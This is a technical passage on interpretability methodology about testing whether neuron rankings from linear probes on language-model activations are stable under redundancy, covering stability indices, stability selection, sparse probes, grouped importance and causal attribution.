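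Redundancy can also make ablation results misleading. Six units in Llama-3.1-8B promote vowel-initial words after "an", and removing any one of them has almost no effect because the other five remain. A small effect from silencing one neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron is unused. The interventions on hallucination neurons have the opposite limitation, since an effect from the selected neurons doesn't rule out others that could play the same role.

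### When weights are the right thing to use

Probe weights are the right choice for building a detector. If the goal is to flag false answers, it doesn't matter whether a neuron encodes falsehood or cancels noise, as long as the combination works on new data. With neurons A and B, the weights (1, −1) use the suppressor B to recover the signal perfectly. Using the activation pattern (1, 0) as weights instead gives an output whose correlation with the signal is only 0.45. Haufe and colleagues also accept such weights for brain-computer interfaces, where accurate decoding matters more than knowing where the signal comes from.

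Some evidence does link large weights to a neuron's importance in its network. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. They estimated each hidden neuron's Shapley value for accuracy and compared it with the average absolute value of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. With the L1 penalty, the two were highly correlated at every network size they tried. Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number needed for the task, and rose in larger networks.

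Those are the network's own weights, which determine what it computes. An L1 penalty during the network's training removes connections, so a neuron with tiny weights can do very little. A lasso probe doesn't change the network. If it sets a neuron's weight to zero, the neuron's connections stay as strong as before, and the model may depend on it heavily. So the result of Dixit and colleagues doesn't apply to probe weights, even when the penalty is the same.

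## How can one test whether a ranking is stable, and why it is not?

A researcher can test a ranking by refitting the probe after changes that shouldn't affect the ranking and checking whether the same neurons still rank highest. If they don't, further tests can show whether redundant neurons are the reason.

### Refitting the probe

Before refitting, the researcher fixes the length of the list, say the top 100 neurons. The refits then change one thing at a time:

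1. Keep the data and the penalty, and change the random seed, the order of the columns and the solver. If the list changes, either several sets of weights are equally good or a solver stopped too early. Tightening the tolerance comes first, because a solver that hasn't converged adds noise to every later comparison.
2. Keep the data, and vary the regularization strength over the range where held-out accuracy is flat, for example within one standard error of its best value. If the list changes, accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer one version, and the ranking partly reflects the researcher's choice of penalty.
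3. Keep the penalty, and refit on resampled data. Resampling whole sentences or questions, not single tokens, keeps examples from the same text together. If the list changes, the ranking partly reflects the sample.
4. Compare the top sets separately for each kind of change, so that the effects don't get mixed up.

Cavus and colleagues ran the resampling step for hallucination neurons. The solver and penalty checks are illustrations based on the earlier worked examples. In the eleven-neuron example, the ridge probe's output correlates with the target at 0.99 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.97 when $\lambda = 10$, so a measure like AUROC would hardly change. But the top rank moves from the separate neuron at $\lambda = 1$ to the ten copies at $\lambda = 10$.

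If a study tunes the penalty on each dataset, it should repeat the tuning in every resample. Otherwise the test covers only part of the procedure that produced the ranking.

### Scoring agreement beyond chance

Two lists share some neurons by chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 share $100 \times 100 / 768 \approx 13$ on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.07. For sets of 400, the similarity is about 0.35, so longer lists look more stable even when the selection is random.

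Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 published stability measures and found that none had all five properties they considered desirable, one of which is a correction for chance. They propose a new index. Suppose $M$ runs each select some of $d$ neurons. Let $q_j$ be the share of runs that select neuron $j$, and $\bar k$ the average number of neurons selected. The index is

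$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,q_j(1-q_j)$$

The numerator is the average variance of a neuron's selection across runs. It is zero if every run selects the same neurons. The denominator is the value expected if each run picked its neurons at random. The index is therefore 1 for identical lists and 0 on average for random ones. If all lists have the same length $k$ and two runs share $r$ neurons on average, it simplifies to

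$$\hat\Phi = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}$$

If two lists of 100 neurons, each chosen from the same 768, share 60 neurons, the index is (60 − 13)/(100 − 13) = 0.54 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.43.

Nogueira and colleagues call values of their index below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent. They borrow these cutoffs from a scale for agreement between human raters, so nothing about neurons supports them. One also can't apply the cutoffs to Jaccard similarities. With hundreds of thousands of units and short lists, the index's chance correction is negligible, and its value is close to the share of each list that two runs have in common. If the lists had equal lengths, the bootstrap Jaccard similarities that Cavus and colleagues report for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (0.47, 0.69 and 0.45) would correspond to about 0.64, 0.82 and 0.62. BioASQ is just below the Jaccard cutoff of 0.7 that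 Cavus and colleagues use, but it would count as excellent on the scale that Nogueira and colleagues use.

All of these scores ignore the order within the list. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*, recommend Spearman's rank correlation for comparing complete rankings. Its drawback for neurons is that a move from place 701 to 720 counts as much as a move from place 1 to 20, so hundreds of neurons that nobody would report can dominate the score.

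### Why resamples of one dataset make a ranking look too stable

Stability should describe how much a ranking would change with new training data from the same source. Nogueira and colleagues start from a definition of this kind but, as is usual, measure stability on bootstrap samples of a single dataset. Chance patterns in that dataset carry over to its resamples.

Suppose two neurons are exactly equally informative about the concept, so that chance alone decides which has the larger covariance with the label. Two independent datasets agree on the order half the time. In a single dataset, however, one of the neurons will be slightly ahead by luck, and resamples tend to preserve its lead. For roughly normal sampling noise, the agreement is:

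| How the two training sets arise | Runs that agree on the order |
|---|---|
| Two fresh datasets | 50% |
| Two separate halves of one dataset | 50% |
| Two bootstrap samples of one dataset | 67% |
| Two training sets from five-fold cross-validation | 77% |

Cross-validation makes a ranking look most stable because any two of its training sets share 75% of their examples. Comparing probes trained on separate halves of the data avoids this overlap. But when one neuron really is better, the smaller training sets make the ranking look less stable than it would be at the full sample size.

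A ranking can look more stable across resamples of one dataset than it would across fresh datasets, and adding more resamples doesn't fix this. Nogueira and colleagues give a formula for confidence intervals on stability, which get narrower as the number of runs grows. If all the runs come from one dataset, the interval narrows around the stability across that dataset's resamples.

Bootstrap samples can also make a probe look less stable, because they contain only about 63% of the distinct examples. With 768 neurons, 2,000 examples and random balanced labels, a logistic probe almost certainly can't separate the classes perfectly, but it almost certainly can on a bootstrap sample, which has only about 1,264 distinct examples. Without a penalty, the probe then has no best weights.

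### Is redundancy the cause?

In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) give three main reasons why the selected features change between datasets: too few observations, highly similar features, and different sets of features that contain the same information. They argue that swapping one near-identical feature for another should count as stable, since the selection still captures the same information. If so, we can detect redundancy by scoring the stability of the same runs both by neuron and by group.

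To test whether redundancy makes a ranking unstable, the researcher clusters the neurons by the absolute correlation of their activations, replaces each selected neuron with its cluster, and recomputes the agreement between runs. In the eleven-neuron example, suppose one run selects {copy 1, $u$} and another selects {copy 2, $u$}, where $u$ is the separate neuron. The runs share one of three distinct neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. It rises to 1 when computed on clusters, because both runs select the group of copies and $u$. A large rise like this suggests that the runs are selecting different neurons from the same redundant group.

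But clustering also raises the agreement expected by chance, because random selections often fall in the same large cluster. Two random pairs from the eleven neurons have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.13 when compared by neuron and 0.85 when compared by cluster. The baseline for the cluster score should therefore be computed by drawing random *neurons* and then assigning them to clusters. Repeating the comparison at several clustering thresholds also helps, since a loose enough threshold puts every neuron in one cluster and guarantees perfect agreement.

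Two published scores include such a correction. Bommert and Rahnenführer pair each neuron that only one run selected with a similar neuron that only the other run selected, and count each pair as shared. Each neuron can belong to only one pair, so if one run selects five copies and another selects a sixth, that counts as one match, not five. They then subtract the average score of random selections, which they estimate by simulation.

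*On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) instead extends the index $\hat\Phi$. For groups of exact copies, the extended index replaces the variance of each neuron's selection with the variance of the number of neurons selected from each group. The two runs above each select one copy, so this variance is zero and the extended index is 1, compared with 0.39 for the original. *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* refines this further by considering how much each neuron contributes to the predictive model, since two correlated neurons may contribute very differently.

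If agreement stays low when measured by cluster, weak signals or too few examples are more likely causes than redundancy. In *Analysis of ensemble feature selection for correlated high-dimensional RNA-Seq cancer data* (2020), redundancy explained little of the instability, because adding highly correlated genes to each list of top genes usually made the lists more similar, but only slightly.

Another check is to refit the probe on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the neurons are nearly uncorrelated and the probe just had too few examples, agreement between the rankings should improve fairly quickly as data is added. Agreement improves much more slowly when the neurons are near-copies. In the earlier two-neuron example, the probe needed about 100 times as much data at a correlation of 0.99 as it did with no correlation.

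Low agreement by cluster doesn't fully rule out redundancy, because a neuron can be a combination of many others without being highly correlated with any of them. Bommert and Rahnenführer acknowledge that their scores don't detect this kind of redundancy. One way to look for it is to regress a neuron that only the first of two runs selected on the neurons that the second run selected. If the first run selects a neuron that is the average of 20 others and the second run selects those 20, the regression predicts the missing neuron perfectly.

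Ranking neurons by how often they are selected across subsamples, a method called stability selection, doesn't replace these checks, because it can rank important neurons low when they are correlated. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) points out that correlated features split their selections between them. If each run picks one of ten near-copies, each copy appears in about 10% of runs, while a weaker neuron without copies may appear in all of them. In the paper's simulation, many features with weak signals were selected more often than noisy copies of the most useful variable, although any one of the copies would have predicted better.

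### Removing the top neuron

A more direct test is to remove the top neuron, refit the probe, and see whether held-out accuracy falls and which neurons gain weight. The tests in this part and the next are illustrations based on the earlier examples.

If the lasso has given one of ten copies a weight of 0.9, removing that copy and refitting the probe moves the whole 0.9 to another copy and leaves the predictions unchanged. Removing the separate neuron changes no other weight, and the probe loses that neuron's information. Repeating the removal shows how many substitutes exist. In this example, accuracy stays the same through the first nine removals of copies and collapses after the tenth.

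For a linear probe without a penalty, there is an exact rule for where the weight goes. Regress the removed neuron $j$ on all the others, and let $b_i$ be the coefficient of neuron $i$ in that regression. After the refit,

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i + b_i\,w_j$$

If two neurons have true weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.99, removing the first raises the second's weight to 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.50. Removing a neuron can also reveal redundant groups that pairwise correlations miss. For example, if a probe puts a weight of 4.5 on a neuron that averages 20 others, removing that neuron gives each of the 20 a weight of 1.

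To test whether a neuron is redundant, one can remove it, refit the probe, and compare the rise in mean squared error with the neuron's original squared weight. Without a penalty, the two are equal if the neuron is standardized and uncorrelated with the rest. If the rise is much smaller, the other neurons have replaced most of what it contributed. Stable accuracy alone isn't enough to show redundancy, because removing a neuron with a small weight never reduces accuracy much.

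### Adding a noisy copy

A researcher can also create redundancy on purpose by copying a highly ranked neuron's activations, adding a little random noise, and giving the probe the copy as an extra input. The language model hasn't changed and the copy contains no new information, so any change in the original neuron's rank comes from the ranking method.

Suppose the target is $s + 0.8t$, where $s$ and $t$ are uncorrelated signals and each has its own neuron. With a ridge strength of 1, the $s$ neuron gets a weight of 0.50 and the $t$ neuron gets 0.40. Adding a noisy copy of the $s$ neuron, with a correlation of 0.99, lowers the original's weight to 0.34 and gives the copy 0.33. The $t$ neuron now ranks first, although its weight is still 0.40.

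The lasso may drop the original and keep the copy. For a neuron with a true weight of 0.3, noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples, the copy enters the lasso path before the original in about 25% of samples, even though it is strictly worse.

The noise should be strong enough that the copy correlates with the original about as much as real neurons correlate with their closest partners. As a control, one can shuffle the copy's activations across examples, which keeps their distribution but removes their relationship with the original and the label. If the shuffled copy changes the ranking as much as the unshuffled one does, redundancy doesn't explain the change.

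### Comparing whole weight vectors

Two probes can have very different weights and still give nearly the same output on every realistic input. The ordinary cosine similarity of their weight vectors misses this because it treats all directions alike, including those in which the activations barely vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a version weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

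$$\mathrm{MCS}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

This equals the correlation between the outputs of probes $u$ and $v$. The two sets of weights compared earlier for neurons with a correlation of 0.99, (0.52, −0.02) and (0.08, 0.42), have an ordinary cosine of only 0.15 but a weighted cosine of 0.99, because they differ mostly in a direction along which the activations barely vary.

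Ying and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts whether a probe trained on one dataset will work on another. They trained logistic probes on hidden states from two Llama models and a Qwen model, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. A straight-line fit on the weighted cosine explained more than 93% of the variance in AUROC in every setting. A fit on the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

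The weighted cosine's advantage depended on the correlations between neurons. When Ying and colleagues kept each neuron's variance but dropped all the covariances, the share explained on general language tasks fell from 94% to 0.2%, so differences in scale alone can't explain the advantage.

They compared probes trained on different datasets, but the same measure can help explain instability between refits. If two refits have a low ordinary cosine but a high weighted cosine on held-out data, they disagree mainly in directions that hardly affect the output, as expected with redundant neurons. If both cosines are low, the probes make different predictions, and weak signals or too few examples are more likely causes than redundancy. The two cosines are equal when the neurons are standardized and uncorrelated. A high weighted cosine doesn't make the neuron ranking reliable. In the two-neuron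 example, the weighted cosine is 0.99 even though the neurons swap places in the ranking.

A study of hierarchical reasoning models shows why the distinction matters. These are small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states, each with 512 dimensions. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained probes on these states with five random seeds and measured the ordinary cosine between probes for the same concept. For Sudoku, it averaged about 0.71 at the last step. For mazes, the results in one of the two states were:

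| Concept | Accuracy | Cosine across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100% | 0.79 |
| On the best path | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| Open but off the path | 98.5% | 0.47 |
| Corner on the path | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

Two random directions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so the directions of the dead-end probes were almost unrelated. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that accuracy doesn't guarantee a reproducible direction.

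However, redundancy may not be the cause. The maze seeds also changed which mazes were in the training set, and an ordinary cosine doesn't measure whether the probes' outputs differed. The least stable probes were also less accurate than the probes for the same concepts in the study's main experiment, where accuracy was 96.6% for dead ends and 98.0% for closeness to the goal. The refits may have used fewer examples or a different balance of classes. If one class is much more common than the other, even 84% accuracy could reflect little signal.

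The Sudoku results suggest that something specific to each seed affected several probes at once. Probes that detect a repeated digit in a row, a column or a box had cosines of about 0.95 with each other, while probes for the same concept from different seeds had a cosine of only 0.71. Shared training examples could produce this pattern, since a chance feature of the sample would shift all three probes in the same direction. Several probes trained on one sample can therefore have nearly the same direction even when a new sample would not reproduce it.

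## What can be reported instead of single-neuron weights?

If a ranking fails these tests, another summary of the same activations may still be stable. The alternatives remove different sources of instability, and each has its own drawback.

### Groups of correlated neurons

The most direct remedy is to stop dividing credit among neurons that carry the same signal. The researcher clusters the neurons as in the stability tests and treats each cluster $G$ as one unit. Its joint contribution to the log-odds is

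$$c_G(x) = \sum_{j \in G} w_j z_j$$

and the standard deviation of $c_G$ over the examples measures how far the group moves the probe's output. The solver and the random seed can change how the weight is divided within a group, but they barely change this figure.

Tolosi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with correlated features*, warn that feature rankings are unreliable when features are correlated. Under ridge, the neurons in a large correlated group drop furthest in the ranking. In the eleven-neuron example with a ridge strength of 1, suppose the main signal has $k$ copies instead of ten. Each copy gets a weight of $1/(k+1)$, and the separate neuron gets 0.15, so the copies all rank ahead of the separate neuron when there are five of them but behind it when there are six. Adding the sixth copy raises the group's joint contribution from 0.83 to 0.86, so the order of the groups stays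 the same.

Adding up the weights is simpler, but it gives the same number only if the neurons are standardized and are close copies with matching signs. The first four rows below use two neurons with a correlation of 0.99 (−0.99 in the fourth), and the last uses the earlier pair in which B cancels a distractor in A.

| Standardized weights | Sum | Sum of absolute weights | SD of joint contribution |
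|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 and 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 and −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 and −0.2, second neuron's sign reversed | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.24 and −2.00 (A and B) | 0.24 | 4.24 | 1.00 |

The plain sum fails when one neuron's activation falls as the other's rises, because their weights then have opposite signs even though they push the output the same way. Taking absolute values fixes that case but exaggerates the importance of neurons whose weights cancel. Sums are also wrong when the neurons have different scales. If two copies contribute equally but one has activations 100 times larger, their raw weights might be 0.5 and 0.005, which add up to 0.505, about half the true total. The joint contribution avoids these problems because it uses the activations as well as the weights.

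A second measure of a group is the accuracy that the probe loses when the researcher removes the whole group and refits. For a linear probe without a penalty, the mean squared error on the training data rises by

$$w_G^\top\left[(C^{-1})_{GG}\right]^{-1}w_G$$

where $w_G$ contains the group's weights and $(C^{-1})_{GG}$ is the group's block of the inverse correlation matrix. For a single neuron, this is the earlier formula $w_j^2/\mathrm{VIF}_j$. Take the two neurons with true weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.99. Removing the first raises the error by 0.002 and removing the second by 0.001, but removing both raises it by 0.25. Tests on one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters.

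Removing a group of neurons without refitting the probe measures how much that probe relies on the group, while refitting it afterwards shows what the remaining neurons can't supply. Wong and colleagues apparently didn't refit when they tested the highest-weight neurons of their classifiers. On a task with ten types of scene, the dense layer scored 83.3% with all its neurons, 83.6% with only its top ten and 81.2% without them, so the top ten were enough but not necessary. On toxic comments, the dense layer fell from 83.3% to 57.9% without its top five neurons. A refit might recover much of that loss, since all the other neurons are still available.

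The drawbacks of reporting groups are that the result no longer identifies a single neuron and that someone has to choose the clustering threshold. As in the stability tests, it helps to report results at two or three thresholds.

*Cluster Stability Selection* recommends a weighted average of each cluster. The common shortcut of keeping one neuron from each cluster and dropping the others can lose information. If ten neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with an underlying signal and their noise is independent, their average has a correlation of 0.99 with the signal, because the noise mostly cancels.

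### How often a neuron is selected

Stability selection replaces the weight with a selection frequency. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure:

1. Draw about 100 random subsamples, each containing half of the examples.
2. Fit a lasso to each subsample and record which neurons get a nonzero weight.
3. Keep the neurons whose share of selections is at least a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

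If each fit selects $q$ of the $p$ neurons on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

For one 768-neuron layer of BERT, with $q = 20$ and $\pi = 0.75$, the bound is 400/(0.5 × 768) ≈ 1.04, or about one false selection. Raising $\pi$ to 0.9 lowers it to 0.65.

The bound assumes that the lasso is no worse than random guessing at picking relevant neurons, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the irrelevant neurons are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of selections. Real neurons are unlikely to meet this condition, because an irrelevant neuron that has a 0.99 correlation with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than an isolated irrelevant neuron. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, but report that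 the bound held up well on real data.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the exchangeability assumption. They draw the subsamples in pairs, with no overlap within a pair, and bound the expected number of selected variables that have a low probability of selection, without deciding which variables are truly relevant. If "low" means no more than the average probability $q/p$, the bound for the BERT example is again at most 1.04. This version suits probing better, because labels from annotators don't come with a correct set of neurons. It guarantees only that the list contains few neurons that the lasso rarely picks, which describes the procedure rather than the network.

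Stability selection reduces the effect of sampling noise and depends less on the choice of penalty strength. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested it on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements. They shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, which destroyed any real relationship between those genes and the outcome. A lasso tuned by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. They estimate that using 100 subsamples takes about three times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation when there are more variables than examples.

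But interchangeable neurons still split the selections among them. If each run picks one of five copies at random, each copy appears in 20% of runs and none reaches a 75% threshold. The final list then omits the signal they share, even if it is the strongest one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention getting around this by counting how often a run selects at least one member of a set. *Cluster Stability Selection* develops the idea and extends the error guarantees to clusters. Large clusters again need a chance baseline. If a run selected 20 of 768 neurons at random, it would include at least one member of a given cluster of 50 about 74% of the time.

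Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, measure how well the variables selected in each subsample together predict variable $j$, without fixing clusters in advance. This score is in effect the $R^2$ from regressing $j$ on the selected set, and a variable is stable if its score is high across subsamples. All five copies score 1, whichever one each run picks. The score also handles the neuron that averages 20 others, because it uses the whole selected set at once.

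On a synthetic dataset, with a stability threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no variables and had a test error of 17.38. The cluster version kept eight, with an error of 9.20, and the method of Zhang and colleagues kept twelve, with an error of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues built this dataset to illustrate the problem, so the gap will often be smaller on other data. The score can also be high for an irrelevant neuron. If its correlation with a neuron selected in a run is 0.99, it scores at least 0.98 in that run. A high score therefore shows that the selected neurons can reconstruct a neuron, but doesn't show that the neuron adds anything.

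### One neuron at a time

Scoring each neuron separately removes the competition between neurons. Antverg and Belinkov do this in their probe-free ranking, which they call Probeless. For each label $z$, they compute the average activation $q_j(z)$ of neuron $j$, then add up the differences over all pairs of labels:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

With two labels, this gives the same ranking as the absolute difference between class means. It only requires averaging and sorting, so there is no penalty, solver or random seed to choose. Each copy of a neuron gets the full score, so the ranking includes all of them, but it doesn't show that they carry the same signal.

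Antverg and Belinkov found some evidence that the ranking is reproducible. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. Probeless was the most consistent across languages of the three rankings they compared. But the formula uses activations in their original units, so part of this agreement could come from a few neurons with large activations that rank highly for every attribute. Standardizing the activations first would remove that possibility.

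Class means can't reveal neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is the difference between two standardized neurons with a correlation of 0.99. Together they determine the target exactly, but each one's correlation with it is only 0.07 in absolute value, so both would rank near the bottom. Redundancy also makes the top-ranked neurons an inefficient set for prediction. Antverg and Belinkov found that probes trained on Probeless's top neurons were usually less accurate than probes trained on those from the other two rankings.

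Neurons with nearly equal scores can still change order from sample to sample. Reporting the scores with intervals, instead of only ranks, shows which neurons are effectively tied.

### The best small subset and its rivals

A researcher who wants a short list of neurons can search for one directly. Gurnee and colleagues do this with $k$-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights. The goal is to find the $k$ neurons that together predict the concept best. This differs from taking the top $k$ neurons in a ranking because a good subset avoids neurons that carry the same information.

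The search is hard because there are about 2.2 trillion ways to choose five neurons from 768. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues use an algorithm that can prove it has found the best subset. For larger $k$, they fit a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, refit, and repeat with fewer neurons each time. Both methods start by discarding all but the neurons with the largest class-mean differences, so the proof covers only subsets of the remaining neurons. A suppressor neuron, which has no class-mean difference, would probably be discarded.

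Finding a provably optimal subset removes the dependence on the solver, and a limit on the number of neurons replaces the lasso penalty. Neither change removes redundancy in the data. If the best subset of three neurons takes one from each of three groups of five exact copies, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 equally good subsets. With near-copies, one of the 125 fits best, but sampling noise may determine which.

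Held-out accuracy often can't distinguish the best subset of neurons from other subsets that score nearly as well. Suppose two subsets give probes that are equally accurate overall, but on 5% of examples exactly one of the two probes is right. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the measured difference in accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, so a subset that scores half a point lower could easily be just as good.

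A report is therefore more informative if it lists all the subsets found within that margin of the best one. A quick way to start is to replace each selected neuron with every unselected neuron in turn, which takes 3,815 small probes for five neurons out of 768. Appearing in every near-optimal subset is much better evidence that a neuron is special than appearing only in the best one. Swapping one neuron at a time misses cases where several neurons together replace one, so the researcher should also repeat the full search with each selected neuron excluded in turn.

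Zhang and colleagues also report several variable sets instead of one. In their breast cancer example, gene 1 has a correlation of 0.974 with gene 3, and gene 2 has a correlation of 0.994 with gene 4. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} share no genes, so their Jaccard similarity is zero, yet models built on them make nearly the same predictions. Putting all four genes in one model would be redundant. Zhang and colleagues argue for reporting all four sets that take one gene from each correlated pair, because the list shows which genes can replace each other. They connect this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with nearly the best accuracy. But ten groups of five copies would give almost ten million equivalent sets, and a description of the groups is then more useful than a list.

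### Changing the basis

Another option is to replace the neurons with uncorrelated combinations of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these combinations and orders them by variance. For the earlier pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99, the components are the sum and the difference.

With the true weights of 0.3 and 0.2, noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples, the standardized weight is 0.50 for the sum and 0.007 for the difference. Each has a standard error of 0.03. The probe's reliance on the sum is therefore clear, and all the uncertainty about how to divide the weight falls on a component that hardly affects the output. (In logistic regression this separation is only approximate.)

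The drawback of using components is that each one usually combines many neurons, so its weight no longer describes any single neuron. Converting the weights back to neurons brings back the instability. The components can also change between samples. If two unrelated groups of neurons have the same size and the same internal correlations, one sample may give a component for each group, while another may give the sum and difference of those two components.

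Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn features that a person can interpret, each active on only a few inputs. *A Few Bad Neurons* compares sycophancy probes on hidden-state dimensions with probes on sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. The weights on hidden-state dimensions clustered around zero without outliers. Most weights on sparse-autoencoder features were also near zero, but a few were very large.

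A few large weights are easier to read than thousands of small ones, but they aren't necessarily more stable. A rarely active feature has a small standard deviation, so it needs a large weight to have much effect on the output, and no standardization is reported for the comparison. For the first five decoded weights of layer 20, three probes trained on different combinations of layers gave similar values, such as 1.12, 1.13 and 1.11. Adding other layers barely changed those weights, but this doesn't show that a new sample would reproduce them.

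The fine-tuning results suggest that the exact choice of units mattered less than the weight plots imply. *A Few Bad Neurons* used each of two probes, whose top weights differed strongly, to choose which units of Gemma-2-2B to fine-tune. On questions about language technology, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to about 50% with either selection. On political questions, it rose from 50% to 80% with the sparse-autoencoder probe's selection and to 86% with the other.

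Learned features can be correlated too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that learned features are subject to splitting, where one concept is spread over several features, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. If several features respond to the same texts, a probe can divide weight among them as arbitrarily as it does among correlated neurons, so a ranking of learned features needs the same stability tests.

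### What the model uses

Causal attribution answers a different question, namely which neurons the language model uses to produce its output. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, using pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". Their measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. For each feedforward unit with activation $v$, they compute

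$$\text{attribution} = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences. The first factor is the difference in the unit's activation, and the second estimates how strongly the unit affects the measure. They calculate the second factor in a version of the model that treats nonlinear steps as linear around the given input.

They then test the units with the highest attribution in the original model. First they set all other units to their average activations and check that the behavior remains. Then they set only the chosen units to their averages and check that the behavior disappears. About 200 units passed both tests almost perfectly, counting a unit twice if it appears at two positions in the sentence.

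The second test matters most for redundancy, because removing the 200 units would leave the behavior intact if the rest of the network contained a full set of substitutes. The test doesn't show that each of the 200 units is needed, since they may replace one another. The evidence is also limited to simple template sentences, with 40 held-out pairs per task.

### Matching claims to evidence

The right summary depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

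| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is a good detector of the concept. | High accuracy on new examples, including text from other sources. The weights can be unstable. | Accuracy on the training data |
| This group of neurons carries information about the concept. | A probe trained on the group alone beats probes trained on random groups of the same size, and new samples give the same result. To claim that other neurons can't replace the group, accuracy must also fall when one removes the whole group and refits. | A large sum of weights |
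| This neuron carries information that no other neurons supply. | Accuracy falls when one removes the neuron and refits, and the neuron appears in nearly all resamples and in every near-optimal subset found. | A large weight, a high class-mean difference, or a place in the single best subset |
| The language model uses this neuron. | Changing the neuron's activation changes the output in the predicted way, and equally large changes to comparable neurons don't. If there is no effect, one must also change its possible substitutes. | Any probe weight, activation pattern or probe accuracy |
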